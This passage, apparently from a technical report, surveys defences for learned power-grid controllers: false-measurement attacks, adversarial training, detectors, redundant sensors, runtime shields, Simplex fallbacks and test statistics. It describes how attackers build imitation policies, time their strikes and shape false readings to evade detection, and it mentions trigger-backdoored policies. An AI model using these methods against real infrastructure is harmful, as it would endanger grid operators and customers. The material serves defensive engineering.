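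Broda-Milian and colleagues then reduced the errors until a standard statistical test couldn't tell the false readings from the true ones. This attack raised consumption by 0.085 and 0.104 for two policies with a continuous range of rates, but by only 0.025 for the policy with fixed rates. The fixed rates barely reduced normal performance, which makes them look like a worthwhile defence.

Fixed steps may not work as well outside home batteries. A slightly wrong charging rate does little harm in a home battery, so an attacker has to change the policy's choice by a large amount, and fixed steps make that harder. Chung and Zhang's policy also chose from fixed steps, and the attacks still multiplied its voltage violations. Dini and colleagues argue that fixed steps limit how well a controller can regulate frequency.

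An attacker without a copy of the policy could still train an imitation on recorded observations and actions, and design the false measurements against the imitation. This attack needed errors of about 13% of each measurement's range to cancel the benefit of the policy with fixed rates, more than four times the size at which the statistical test began to detect them. For one of the policies with continuous rates, about 6% was enough. Random errors did no significant harm even at 20%.

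### Measuring robustness and recovery

A controller can fail in ways that a single score doesn't show. Tjhay and colleagues propose separate measures for robustness, meaning how well the controller performs while the readings are false, and resilience, meaning how quickly its performance recovers. For robustness, they compare the reward with and without false readings, and measure how often the recommended action changes, how different the new action is, and how long the grid survives. They also calculate the reward per action, because a misled policy may keep the grid running only through many unnecessary switching actions.

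Some researchers measure resilience by recording how long performance keeps falling, how long it takes to recover and the total reward lost during that time. They also compare the state of the grid with the state it would have been in without the attack.

One study tested a policy for relieving overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to four weeks each. In the first test, random faults made meters fail or give wrong values for about half an hour at a time. In the second, an attacker estimated the policy's gradients and changed readings by up to 10% at every step. Reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal in these two tests. In the third, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning chose when to strike and which readings to change, and every measure in the comparison fell below 30%.

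The estimated-slope attack changed fewer than two actions per thousand steps, while the learned attacker changed 53. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and a simple range check would catch many of those. Timing probably still accounts for some of the difference, because most errors do little harm in most five-minute steps, and the learned attacker could wait for a step when an error would do a lot.

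Under the learned attacker, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return to its closest match with the undisturbed state. After random faults, it took about a day. The measures also identify the meters whose false readings most often change the policy's action. In this test, those were the power-line meters and the load meter at one substation, so an owner should protect them first. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify how good a score must be before a controller is safe to use.

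### False readings in frequency control

Load-frequency control adjusts generators to keep a grid's frequency at its normal value, and false readings can disrupt it within seconds. Dini and colleagues simulated a 39-bus grid with three areas, each run by its own policy. The policies were trained together, but in operation each used only measurements from its own area. The researchers then added random errors to the frequency and power-exchange readings in one area.

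Frequency control deteriorated badly in that area and also worsened in the other two, even though their own readings were accurate. The disturbance lasted several seconds longer than the attack. One of the policy's inputs is a running total of past errors, so the false readings still affected that total after the sensor returned to normal. After removing a false signal, an owner may therefore also have to reset any stored values it corrupted.

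Random errors did serious harm here but almost none in the battery experiment. Results from one kind of controller are a poor guide to how another will respond, especially when one acts hourly and the other several times a second.

Dini and colleagues point out that the link from a generator's control centre to the generator is usually encrypted, but the link that brings in measurements is less likely to be. Authenticating those measurements would stop an intruder on the network from changing them unnoticed, but it wouldn't help if the intruder had taken over the sensor.

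### Training the policy against an attacker

Adversarial training gives the policy false readings during training so that it learns to act sensibly despite them. The aim is

max over policies [ min over permitted attacks (expected total reward) ]

The inner part finds the attack that most damages a given policy, within a limit on what the attacker may change, and the outer part finds the policy that performs best against its own worst attack.

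The voltage controller shows why this can cost performance. Suppose the true voltage starts anywhere from 0.96 to 1.04, and the policy may apply any fraction k of its usual correction. If the attacker can shift the reading by up to D, the largest remaining voltage error after one order is

0.04(1 − k) + kD.

When D is 0.01, the best choice is the full correction, k = 1, which leaves a worst error of 0.01. When D is 0.06, as in the attack at the start of this section, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.02k, so the best choice is k = 0. The most robust policy then ignores its sensor and never moves the device. This limits the worst error to 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary policy. But when there is no attack, the robust policy leaves a voltage of 0.96 unchanged, while the ordinary policy would correct it to 1.00.

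Neural networks can become somewhat more robust to false measurements without responding less to real changes. Their outputs may change more sharply with the measurements than control requires, and training on slightly false readings can reduce this excess sensitivity. How much responsiveness a controller must lose should therefore depend heavily on how powerful an attacker the designer assumes.

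Broda-Milian and colleagues alternated between training the policy and training a powerful attacker that could change the electricity price by 52% of its range and the battery's charge reading by 32%. The resulting policy almost entirely resisted the attacker it had trained against and lost less performance than an ordinary policy under every attack they tried. But it used more electricity in normal operation, which cancelled the electricity it saved under attack. They don't generally recommend the method against white-box attacks on this task, though they think it might suit a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site, where an attack could affect the whole grid.

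Dini and colleagues trained their frequency controllers normally, then retrained them for 100 episodes with gradient-based errors in their measurements. They report that, when the size of these errors was well chosen, the retrained controllers handled false readings acceptably and stayed close to normal performance when there was no attack. However, they tested the controllers only with random errors, which are weaker than those used in retraining, so the test doesn't show how the controllers would handle a deliberate attack.

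Adversarial training improved a controller's normal performance in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which used a policy that had won a grid-control competition. The attacker disconnected power lines on a 36-substation grid, at most once every 50 steps, and didn't falsify any data. A controller that does nothing on an undisturbed grid scores 0, and the figures in brackets are the five-minute steps survived out of 864 (three days).

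| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 (738) | −72 (65) | −77 (46) |
| Random | 42 (746) | −60 (102) | −86 (24) |
| Learned | 56 (864) | −24 (308) | −39 (333) |

The policy trained against the learned attacker had no blackouts when nobody attacked, probably because lines also fail or go out for maintenance in normal operation, so training with disconnections helped there too. By contrast, a policy trained with false readings learns to rely less on its sensors, which is usually a disadvantage when the sensors are right.

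### Why robustness to one attack may not extend to others

The table also shows the main weakness of adversarial training, which is that it may not protect against attacks the policy didn't train on. The policy trained against random disconnections did better against those, but it survived only 24 steps against the learned attacker, compared with 46 for the policy without adversarial training. The difference is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the results, so the training may not have made the policy worse against the learned attacker, but it clearly didn't help.

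Even the strongest result in the table may be optimistic. Pan and colleagues trained the attacker once, against the original policy, then used it to both train and test the new policy. A real attacker could study the new policy and look for weaknesses the old attacker never tried. Repeating the process with a new attacker each time would come closer to solving the full problem, but the researchers left that for later work, noting earlier evidence that this approach learns slowly and may not produce more robust policies.

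Chung and Zhang trained their policy with PGD, expecting that resistance to the stronger attack would also cover FGSM. That is reasonable for attacks that use the policy's gradients and stay within the same size limit, but not for an attacker who makes larger changes or falsifies a battery's charge reading when the training changed only voltages. Tjhay's tests give another reason for caution, because the policy coped well with gradient-based false readings but failed against a learned attacker that chose when to strike.

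Keeping the policy secret is also weak protection. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker on the competition winner's policy, then used it against a different team's policy, whose survival time fell from 451 steps to 98. Some power lines are critical under any policy, so an attacker who finds them needs to know little about the controller. The winner had scored much higher than the other policy in normal operation but did worse under this attack, so a policy that ranks higher in normal operation may not be safer.

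### Detecting false readings

An anomaly detector does not change the policy, so it affects normal performance only when it raises a false alarm. The residual test is the oldest kind. According to Mohamed and Kundur, engineers developed residual tests to catch grossly wrong values, usually from telemetry faults, and they are poor at catching errors designed to look normal.

Checking how readings change over time can expose false ones that otherwise look normal. In the battery experiment, the statistical test did not distinguish the false readings as a group from real ones, but it clearly did when the researchers applied it to the changes between consecutive readings. The attack calculated each false reading without regard to the previous one, so the sequence was more erratic than real weather and demand would be.

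The test was close to a best case for the defender because it compared a year of false readings with the true readings for the same year, which an owner under attack wouldn't have. Of the individual changes, 97.6% were within the normal range, so an attack that lasted an hour would be hard to detect. Broda-Milian and colleagues warn that new habits, such as charging electric cars, can change the pattern of readings without an attack. Presumably, an attacker who knew about the test could make the false readings smoother in exchange for doing less damage.

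Mohamed and Kundur compared two detectors for frequency control. The first, an anomaly detector, learned what normal operation looks like and flagged anything different. The second trained on attacks that the learned attacker had produced. They distinguished attacks from normal operation with 100% and 99.8% accuracy. When they had to pick out the attacks that would trip a protection relay, the detector trained on attacks got 98.6% right and the anomaly detector only 74.5%, because it also flagged attacks that failed to trip anything.

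The better detector was tested on attacks from the same source as its training attacks, so it has the same weakness as an adversarially trained policy. Attacks also made up three-quarters of the records, while a real controller may go for years without one. A detector that checked consecutive 15-second stretches of data and wrongly flagged one normal stretch in a thousand would raise about six false alarms a day, and operators would have to decide each time whether to disconnect the controller.

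### Redundant sensors and deliberate changes

Extra sensors can help defend a controller whichever method the attacker uses. If two sensors correctly read 1.029 and 1.030 and a third falsely reads 0.971, the average is 1.010 but the median is 1.029. A controller that uses the median is therefore almost unaffected by one false sensor, and the attacker would have to falsify two of the three. Unlike adversarial training, taking the median doesn't require the designer to guess what the false readings will look like, and it doesn't reduce control performance.

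The protection depends on the sensors being separate. If all three send their readings through the same remote terminal unit, an intruder who takes over that unit can change all the readings, and the attackers in Poland compromised such units. Three sensors of the same model may also share a software flaw. A second sensor with its own communication link probably protects better than several on the same link, although if the two disagree, an operator can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong.

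Separate sensors at every connection point would be expensive on a large network. The owner could start with the meters that most influence the policy's actions, according to Tjhay's measures, and those whose protection would prevent hidden attacks on the state estimator, though the two groups may differ.

Another approach is to change the system slightly and check that the readings respond. If the voltage controller's owner adds 0.1 Mvar at a random moment, the true voltage should rise by 0.002. If an intruder is replaying old readings, they won't show that rise. The check doesn't detect the constant error of −0.06, because the false reading rises and falls with the true one. On a real line, a change of 0.002 might also be too small to distinguish from noise. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) builds on earlier work of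 this kind for virtual power plants, groups of small generators and batteries that run as one.

Moving-target defences keep changing the grid's settings so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In the residual test, this changes H, so the attacker's Hc, built from the old H, no longer fits. *ROAM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the changes, which adds a second learned component that also needs protection. Moving-target defences do not protect a controller that reads a single sensor directly, because an attacker can falsify that sensor without knowing H.

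## Checks and fallback controllers outside the learned model

A policy can output a harmful command because of a backdoor, a false measurement or poor training. Code review, adversarial training and input filters each address only some of these causes. A runtime shield checks the command itself, so it can stop a harmful one even if the cause is unknown.

Suppose the voltage is 1.03, the sensors are accurate, and a trigger makes a backdoored policy request 2 Mvar more. The shield calculates 1.03 + 0.02 × 2 = 1.07, which is above the limit of 1.05, and reduces the request to 1 Mvar. The owner doesn't need a clean policy for comparison or any knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

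### From the proposed order to the equipment

In each control cycle, the policy receives measurements and proposes an order. The shield predicts the result, usually with a model of the process. If the result is acceptable, the order goes to the equipment unchanged. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with the nearest acceptable order or blocks it, which leaves the equipment at its present setting. If no acceptable order exists, a fallback controller takes over, usually a conventional one that engineers have analysed in advance. Some designs return control to the policy once the process is well clear of its limits.

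If the shield runs beside the policy, an attacker who forges orders on the command channel bypasses both. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) describes a filter between the controller and the actuator, which forged orders must also pass through. According to the paper, an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the process in its normal range, which makes the damage smaller but lets it continue for longer. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can do more damage quickly, and a filter at the actuator is most useful against this kind of attack.

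### Predictions, fixed limits and barrier functions

The simplest shield simulates one step ahead. For the voltage controller this takes one multiplication, while for a transmission grid it takes a full power-flow calculation. One step may not be enough, because a switching order can leave every line within its capacity now and still make an overload unavoidable at the evening peak.

A fixed limit, such as 2 Mvar in either direction, needs neither a prediction nor a measurement, so it takes little computation and is hard to defeat with false data. However, it stays the same no matter how close the voltage already is to the edge of its band.

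A barrier function makes the limit depend on the distance to danger. It is a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive when the process is safe and negative when it isn't. For the upper voltage limit, h = 1.05 − V. The version that Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, use for control in discrete steps requires every order to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state), with 0 < γ < 1.

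If γ is 0.5, an order may use at most half the remaining distance to the limit. At 1.03, the distance to 1.05 is 0.02, so the voltage may rise to 1.04 and the shield permits 0.5 Mvar. On the next step it permits 0.25 Mvar, then 0.125. The voltage can approach 1.05 but never pass it. A second function, V − 0.95, does the same for the lower limit. Among the orders that satisfy the inequality, the shield selects the one closest to the policy's.

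The gradual approach adds little to a one-step check for this device, because the device changes the voltage at once and can reverse the change just as fast. The approach is more useful for a system with momentum, such as a moving drone, which needs room to stop.

### Switching to a controller with a proof

Another design, the Simplex architecture, leaves the policy's commands unchanged until they become dangerous, then switches to a second controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to set the voltage of a solar installation in a simulated microgrid. The fallback is a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

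The researchers first proved that the fallback is safe. They did this with a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state, zero or positive in all others, and satisfies

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

while the fallback is in control. Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero, so the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. The fallback can't push the process over the edge, and from any state where h is positive it can keep the process safe indefinitely.

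A decision module then has to keep the neural network from driving the system's state out of that region. In each cycle, it estimates what h would be one step after the network's proposed command and subtracts the largest error the estimate could contain. The fallback controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range for which that error was calculated.

The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds. Damare and colleagues used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage to test whether the switch came too early. The fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The switch came about 9 milliseconds before the violation, so the safety check excluded very little of the useful operating range. In 100 ordinary runs, the neural network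 never triggered the switch. It brought the voltage to its target in about 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the droop controller.

Damare and colleagues also searched 100,000 starting states for ones that would make the network misbehave, and found 19 across three versions of the microgrid. All 19 led to a violation when the network worked alone, and none did when the fallback was available. This is good evidence that the architecture can contain a policy's own mistakes. But they describe no attack on the readings that the decision module uses. Their fallback, a droop controller, also takes the same inputs as the neural network, so a false reading could cause errors in both.

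### Why the shield needs its own measurements

In the attack on the voltage sensor, the true voltage is 1.03, the false reading is 0.97 and the policy orders 1.5 Mvar more. A shield that uses the same reading predicts 0.97 + 0.03 = 1.00 and approves the order, and the true voltage rises to 1.06. A shield with a barrier function does no better, because the distance to the upper limit calculated from 0.97 is 0.08, and with γ at 0.5 the shield would permit up to 2 Mvar.

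A shield with an independent, accurate reading of 1.03 predicts 1.06, so it permits at most (1.05 − 1.03) / 0.02 = 1.0 Mvar, which keeps the line within its band.

If the owner instead limits the policy to 0.5 Mvar per step and adds no sensor, the true voltage rises to 1.04, then 1.05, then 1.06, while the false reading climbs from 0.97 to 1.00. The limit delays the violation until the third step but doesn't prevent it. The delay helps if someone with an accurate reading can act in that time. A shield therefore needs its own sensor and communication link, both out of reach of an attacker who has compromised the policy's sensor.

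Even then, the shield limits the attack's effect but doesn't correct it. After the order of 1.0 Mvar, the true voltage stays at 1.05, although the right order would have been 1.5 Mvar less. The policy now receives a reading of 0.99, so it keeps ordering another 0.5 Mvar and the shield keeps blocking the order. An operator who sees the same order blocked repeatedly at least has a reason to compare the two sensors.

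Tan and colleagues tested two shields on a drone that had to stay inside a square. An ordinary barrier-function shield was active throughout, and the researchers falsified one position measurement in four ways: fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it or shifting it. The drone left the square under two of the four attacks in simulation and three of the four in real flight. The researchers then turned on a second shield, which compares sensors, and it brought the drone back inside every time.

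This second shield does not rely on any particular sensor being correct. It uses recent measurements and commands to compute the states that fit each combination of sensors that could be correct, and it allows a new command only if it is safe in all of these states. In the voltage example, suppose two sensors read 0.97 and 1.03, and exactly one is false, but it could be either. Any command from −1 to +4 Mvar keeps the line in its band if the first is right, and any command from −4 to +1 Mvar does so if the second is right. The shield allows only the overlap, from −1 to +1 Mvar, which is safe whichever reading is false.

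The method assumes a limit on the number of attacked sensors, which in the drone test was one of eight measurements. The flight test was also easier than a real attack would be. The second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the unaltered readings matched exactly, and the researchers altered the data inside the drone's computer. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to general nonlinear systems, which an owner would need for power-flow equations.

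### A shield for simulated grid operation

In the most direct test on a power grid, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) trained policies with PPO on a small simulated grid. A shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed its thermal limit. In the two-level version, an upper policy chose from a predefined list of switching actions and a lower layer checked its choices.

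Malik tested the policies on the small grid, both in normal operation and with a line forced out of service, and then on a larger grid without retraining. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours if a step is five minutes. The table gives the highest line loading in each run, averaged across runs. A loading of 1 means the line is at its limit.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
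|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| Small grid, normal | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Small grid, normal | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Small grid, line out | Policy alone | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line out | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line out | Two levels with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
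| Larger grid | Policy alone | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield without two levels | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Two levels without shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Two levels with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With a line out, the shield roughly tripled the policy's survival time, but peak line loading still averaged 1.14 times the limit. A shield can't prevent an outage, and blocking an action doesn't prevent an overload if every available action leaves a line overloaded.

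The two-level controller survived every run and needed only one veto in four runs, so the shield itself can't have contributed much to its survival. The restricted list of actions may be the main reason it survived, but Malik gives no outage result for the two-level controller without a shield. On the larger grid, every version lasted the full 200 steps, including the unprotected policy, so that test was too easy to show whether the shield helps survival.

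The study tested the shield against line outages, not an attacker. The measurements were correct, and the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that produced the results, so the study did not cover false readings or wrong models, two of the main ways a shield can fail. The preprint also contradicts itself on how the shield works. The main text describes a search for the closest safe action and a limit typically set at 1.0, while the appendix describes doing nothing after a veto and a limit of 0.98. The preprint also still contains a note to insert the charts. Its reported numbers are best treated as preliminary.

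### Checking the controller from protected hardware

A shield can't stop an intruder who takes over the controller and can rewrite the shield too. Running the shield on a separate device solves this, but the device costs money and takes up space. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts the check on the controller's own chip, inside a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the processor whose memory ordinary software can't read or change.

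The protected part receives the sensor data first, stores the controller's settings and checks every output. It first checks that the output arrives on time. It then checks that the controlled quantity stays between two curves,

set-point ± e^(−ωξt),

where t is time and ω and ξ describe how quickly and smoothly the system should settle. The permitted range narrows as the system approaches its target. If the measured value leaves the range, a second controller takes over, one with no network connection.

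The design leaves the main controller outside the protected part because large programs are hard to verify and each update would give attackers another way in. This applies especially to machine-learning controllers.

Longari and colleagues tested the design on a car's anti-lock brakes, which run on a conventional controller with a cycle of 5,000 microseconds. On a low- to mid-range development board, the check added 502 microseconds per cycle, or 10%. Storing the curves in a table instead of calculating them each time cut this to 27 microseconds, or about 0.5%. They call both delays negligible, but 10% could be a problem for a neural network that already needs most of the cycle.

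In simulation, the check took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds to detect an attack. The attack that took longest to detect did little harm. Slowing from 35 to 5 metres per second took 62.9 metres without an attack. The worst attack increased this distance to 90.7 metres without CyFence and 63.9 metres with it. An attacker can escape detection by keeping the system between the two curves, but in this application the brakes then still work properly.

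A grid owner couldn't copy the check directly, because its curves come from the known response of a linear controller to a fixed target, and a neural policy has no such formula. The owner could put a different rule inside the protected part, such as the barrier condition on voltage. A more serious gap is that Longari and colleagues treat sensor data arriving over the network as trustworthy. Protected hardware stops an intruder from rewriting the check, but the check would still allow +1.5 Mvar if it received a false reading of 0.97.

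### How quickly each part has to recover

An intruder who takes over a device may do harm until a restart or a clean replacement restores normal control. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (Badr and Al Maruf, October 2025) works out how long each device in a connected system can take to recover. It again uses a function h that is positive when the system is safe, and it assumes that normal operation keeps h at or above a margin c.

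Each device i gets a criticality index ρᵢ. This is a negative number that measures how fast the worst possible orders from that device could reduce h, compared with its normal orders. If Tᵢ is the device's recovery time, the system stays safe as long as

ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … + c ≥ 0.

Suppose the voltage line has a large and a small reactive-power device. An intruder could use the large one to raise the voltage by 0.01 a minute and the small one to raise it by 0.002. If normal operation keeps the voltage at or below 1.02, the margin to the upper limit is 0.03. Recovery times of two minutes for the large device and five for the small one just satisfy the condition, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.03. If the large device took three minutes to recover, it could use up the whole margin by itself, and the small one would have to recover instantly. The owner should therefore spend money on fast recovery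 for the large device first.

The sum covers attacks in any order and with any overlap because it includes the worst that each device can do. Without it, an engineer would have to consider an unlimited number of possible timings. But adding worst cases can require faster recovery than the system needs. Badr and Al Maruf reduce this excess by dividing the margin into bands and calculating a separate index for each.

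In the simulated test, three connected rooms had to keep an average temperature between 15 and 20°C. The method gave one room, whose heater had the narrowest range, about 11 times as long to recover as the other two. The average stayed within limits whether the attacks were simultaneous, sequential or partly overlapping. Lengthening the recovery times by roughly 26% to 39% made the average fall below 15°C. The recovery times, from about 0.009 to 0.1 seconds, don't apply to real buildings, because the simulated heaters can change a room's temperature by tens of degrees a second.

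The condition also assumes that devices under normal control never make matters worse once part of the margin is gone. A false reading breaks this assumption because even an intact policy issues wrong commands for as long as the reading is false. Badr and Al Maruf cover only attacks on the commands sent to equipment and leave attacks on sensors and communication links to later work.

### When the shield's model is wrong

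A shield with perfect measurements can still predict badly if its model is wrong. If 1 Mvar raises the voltage by 0.01 in the model, the shield predicts 1.045 for an order of 1.5 Mvar at 1.03 and approves it, but the voltage actually rises to 1.06. An attacker could put the same false figure of 0.01 into a training simulator, so an owner who builds the shield from that simulator gives the policy and its check the same flaw. The shield's model should come from a separate source.

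The owner can allow for uncertainty by using the worst plausible value. If 1 Mvar might raise the voltage by anywhere from 0.015 to 0.03, the shield must use 0.03, so at a voltage of 1.03 it permits 0.67 Mvar instead of 1.0. Greater uncertainty about the line therefore makes the shield block more of the controller's useful actions.

*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) automatically derives shields for learned energy controllers from a description of the system. Their safety guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real system could do, forecast errors stay within known bounds, and some available command always leads to a state where control can remain safe. To save computing time, the software enforces limits on power flows between connection points only for the expected forecast. A line could therefore overload when the forecast is wrong, even if each device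 behaves as the model predicts.

Damare and colleagues measured part of this error. In the set-up for the switching test, the voltage in their mathematical model differed from that in a detailed simulator by at most 0.08%. The voltage was still 0.46% below the limit at the moment of switching, which left enough room for this difference. However, they compared two models, and a real microgrid would add measurement noise and ageing equipment. They leave noise and other uncertainty to future work.

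### When no permitted order remains

Comparing sensors can leave the shield with no safe choice. If one sensor reads 0.92 and the other 1.03, the first reading requires at least 1.5 Mvar more and the second allows at most 1.0, so no order is safe for both. On this line, this happens whenever two equally plausible readings differ by more than 0.10, the width of the band. An attacker who controls one sensor can create that difference.

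Tan and colleagues prove that their shield is safe only if a permitted command always exists, which they acknowledge is hard to verify. When none existed, their drone received a command to stop moving. Tan, Ong and colleagues study cases where false readings make the true state impossible to determine in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024). They derive conditions on the safe region that engineers can check before deployment.

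A drone can usually hover safely, but a grid has no equivalent safe state. If the voltage really is 0.92, customers will continue to have low voltage if the device does nothing, and a rising load will make it worse. For each controller, the owner has to choose a last resort in advance and check that it is tolerable in both possible states. A relay with its own sensor can then disconnect the device if the choice turns out badly. Deciding when to disconnect a suspect component is a separate question that involves the safety functions that depend on it.

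### Fallbacks that are too slow or untested

A fallback helps only if it takes over before damage occurs. In the microgrid test, about 9 milliseconds separated the switch from the violation. The neural network ran on an off-campus computer, and messages took 4.3 milliseconds round trip. The decision module avoided that delay because it ran inside the simulator with the microgrid model. If it had depended on a network link with a 10-millisecond delay, the fallback could have started too late.

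Ordinary grid protection is a last resort that can respond slowly to an attack or miss it. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, list typical settings for a 60 Hz grid whose frequency should stay within 0.5 Hz of normal. Protection disconnects generators immediately at 61.8 Hz, but only after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz and after nine minutes at 60.6 Hz. An attacker could hold the frequency at 60.55 Hz, outside the safe range, without triggering this protection. Low frequencies are better covered because relays start to disconnect customers without delay at 59.3 Hz.

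Maiti and Dey argue that engineers designed these settings for natural faults, and propose a learned agent that triggers protection earlier. They formally verify its neural network before use. The agent might respond faster than the fixed settings, but replacing them with it would leave a learned controller as the last check on other learned controllers.

A fallback may also fail because nobody has used it recently. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is manual control, which fewer staff may be able to do well after four years of automatic operation. A proof can also go out of date. Damare and colleagues' proof covers a battery that stays in one mode, so it would not apply if the battery switched from discharging to charging during operation. The owner should schedule runs of the fallback on the real equipment for times when a failure would do little harm.

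Some good fallbacks have no proof of safety because their calculations are too complex to analyse in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, the method prevented F-16 aircraft flying in a group from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. An owner could use this method for a complicated fallback, but the checks would need accurate measurements and a sound model.

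### Attackers who provoke constant intervention

An attacker may be able to keep the owner from using the learned controller by sending false readings that repeatedly trigger the fallback, even if no harmful order gets past the shield. If the fallback performs much worse, the owner loses money or reserve capacity. If control keeps switching between the two, the equipment may also wear out faster.

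In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). An attacker who triggers the switch once therefore removes the learned policy until somebody restores it. The newer design in that paper can return control automatically. Damare and colleagues also do this, waiting until the process looks likely to stay safe for a chosen number of steps. In their tests, the neural network regained control after an average of 7 to 19 steps, or no more than about 0.06 seconds. Such a quick return suits a single mistake, but a persistent attacker could trigger the switch again almost immediately.

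Repeated attacks can also defeat a recovery plan that could handle each attack on its own. Badr and Al Maruf's guarantee requires a minimum gap between rounds of attacks, long enough for normal control to restore the full margin. Suppose the first attack on the two voltage devices uses up the margin of 0.03, and normal control restores 0.01 a minute. Restoring the full margin then takes three minutes. If the next attack begins after two, the margin is only 0.02, and the same attack takes the voltage to 1.06. The owner can't control when attacks begin, so the plan needs a larger margin, faster restoration, or a rule that keeps a device under fallback control after several interventions in a short time, so that a person can look for the cause before the policy returns.

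Some systems also learn from each intervention. Damare and colleagues retrained the neural network while the fallback was in control, using the situation that had triggered the switch. With longer fallback periods, the retrained network handled all 19 dangerous starting states safely. But an attacker who can provoke interventions can also influence what the network learns from them, and each round of retraining replaces the policy the owner tested with an untested one.

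## Approving the controller, and approving it again after changes

An owner approves one version of a policy, with particular settings, for a particular piece of equipment. The tests behind that approval are weak evidence about a retrained version, or about the same version after someone replaces the transformer next to the equipment.

### From simulation to limited authority

CISA advises owners to introduce an AI system as they would any new OT system, by testing whether it causes delays or works badly with other equipment. The tests start where a failure would do little harm and move towards the real process. CISA leaves owners to decide how much testing is enough before the policy reaches the live system.

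Engineers can run the voltage policy through thousands of simulated days, including storms and line failures that might happen on the real line once a decade. Virtualised controllers, which are software copies of the control device, make this faster where the physical effects don't matter. Simulation is good at exposing a badly trained policy, but it can't expose an error that the test simulator shares with the training simulator. An independent second simulator is also useful for this reason.

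Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which use the real control device, can reveal problems with timing, rounding and units. Suppose the device is slow, so the policy always acts on the previous reading. The voltage starts at 0.96, and the policy adds 2 Mvar, which raises it to 1.00. But the policy still receives the 0.96 reading, so it adds another 2 Mvar and the voltage rises to 1.04. It then receives 1.00 and does nothing, then receives 1.04 twice and lowers the voltage by 0.04 each time, back to 0.96. This cycle would repeat indefinitely, even if the policy was perfect in a simulator without delay.

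The owner can then run the policy in what is often called shadow operation. The policy receives live telemetry, but its orders only go into a log while the existing controller keeps running the line. The log shows how the policy handles late or missing readings and how often the runtime shield would have blocked it. It can also reveal that the policy orders 4 Mvar where operators' records show that 2 was enough.

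In pure shadow operation, the log can't show the swings caused by a delay, because the policy's orders never affect its next reading. The existing controller also keeps the voltage close to 1.00, so the policy rarely encounters bad voltages. The six months of advice at Yokkaichi were more informative, because operators entered the recommendations they accepted and the plant responded.

Running the controller with limited authority is the first test of the whole control loop. The owner might allow changes of at most 0.5 Mvar, during staffed hours, with the fallback controller ready. This can reveal how the real line responds and whether neighbouring devices react to the policy's commands. Those devices may not react to a change of 0.5 Mvar but may react to one of 2 Mvar, so each increase in authority needs its own trial, with a pass mark that the owner sets in writing beforehand. CISA rightly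 treats the first period on the live system as additional testing.

### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose the policy completes 3,000 simulated days without a failure. If its true chance of failing on any day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

A policy that failed on more than 0.1% of days would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Engineers call this an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For other test lengths, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

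A failure rate of 0.1% a day works out to about one failure every 2.7 years. That may be tolerable for one small device, but if a vendor runs the same policy at 400 sites, one of them will fail every two and a half days on average.

The bound is also too weak for most safety functions. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades these functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously, the lowest grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To show that by testing alone, at the same confidence, an owner would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. Testing many copies in parallel shortens the test, but only if they face different conditions. The time required is a good reason to leave the last line of defence to a relay that engineers can analyse.

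Testers often create 3,000 runs by making a hundred slightly noisy copies of each of 30 recorded days, which makes the bound weaker than it looks. If the policy's success depends mostly on the original day's weather and load, the test is closer to 30 independent runs, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%.

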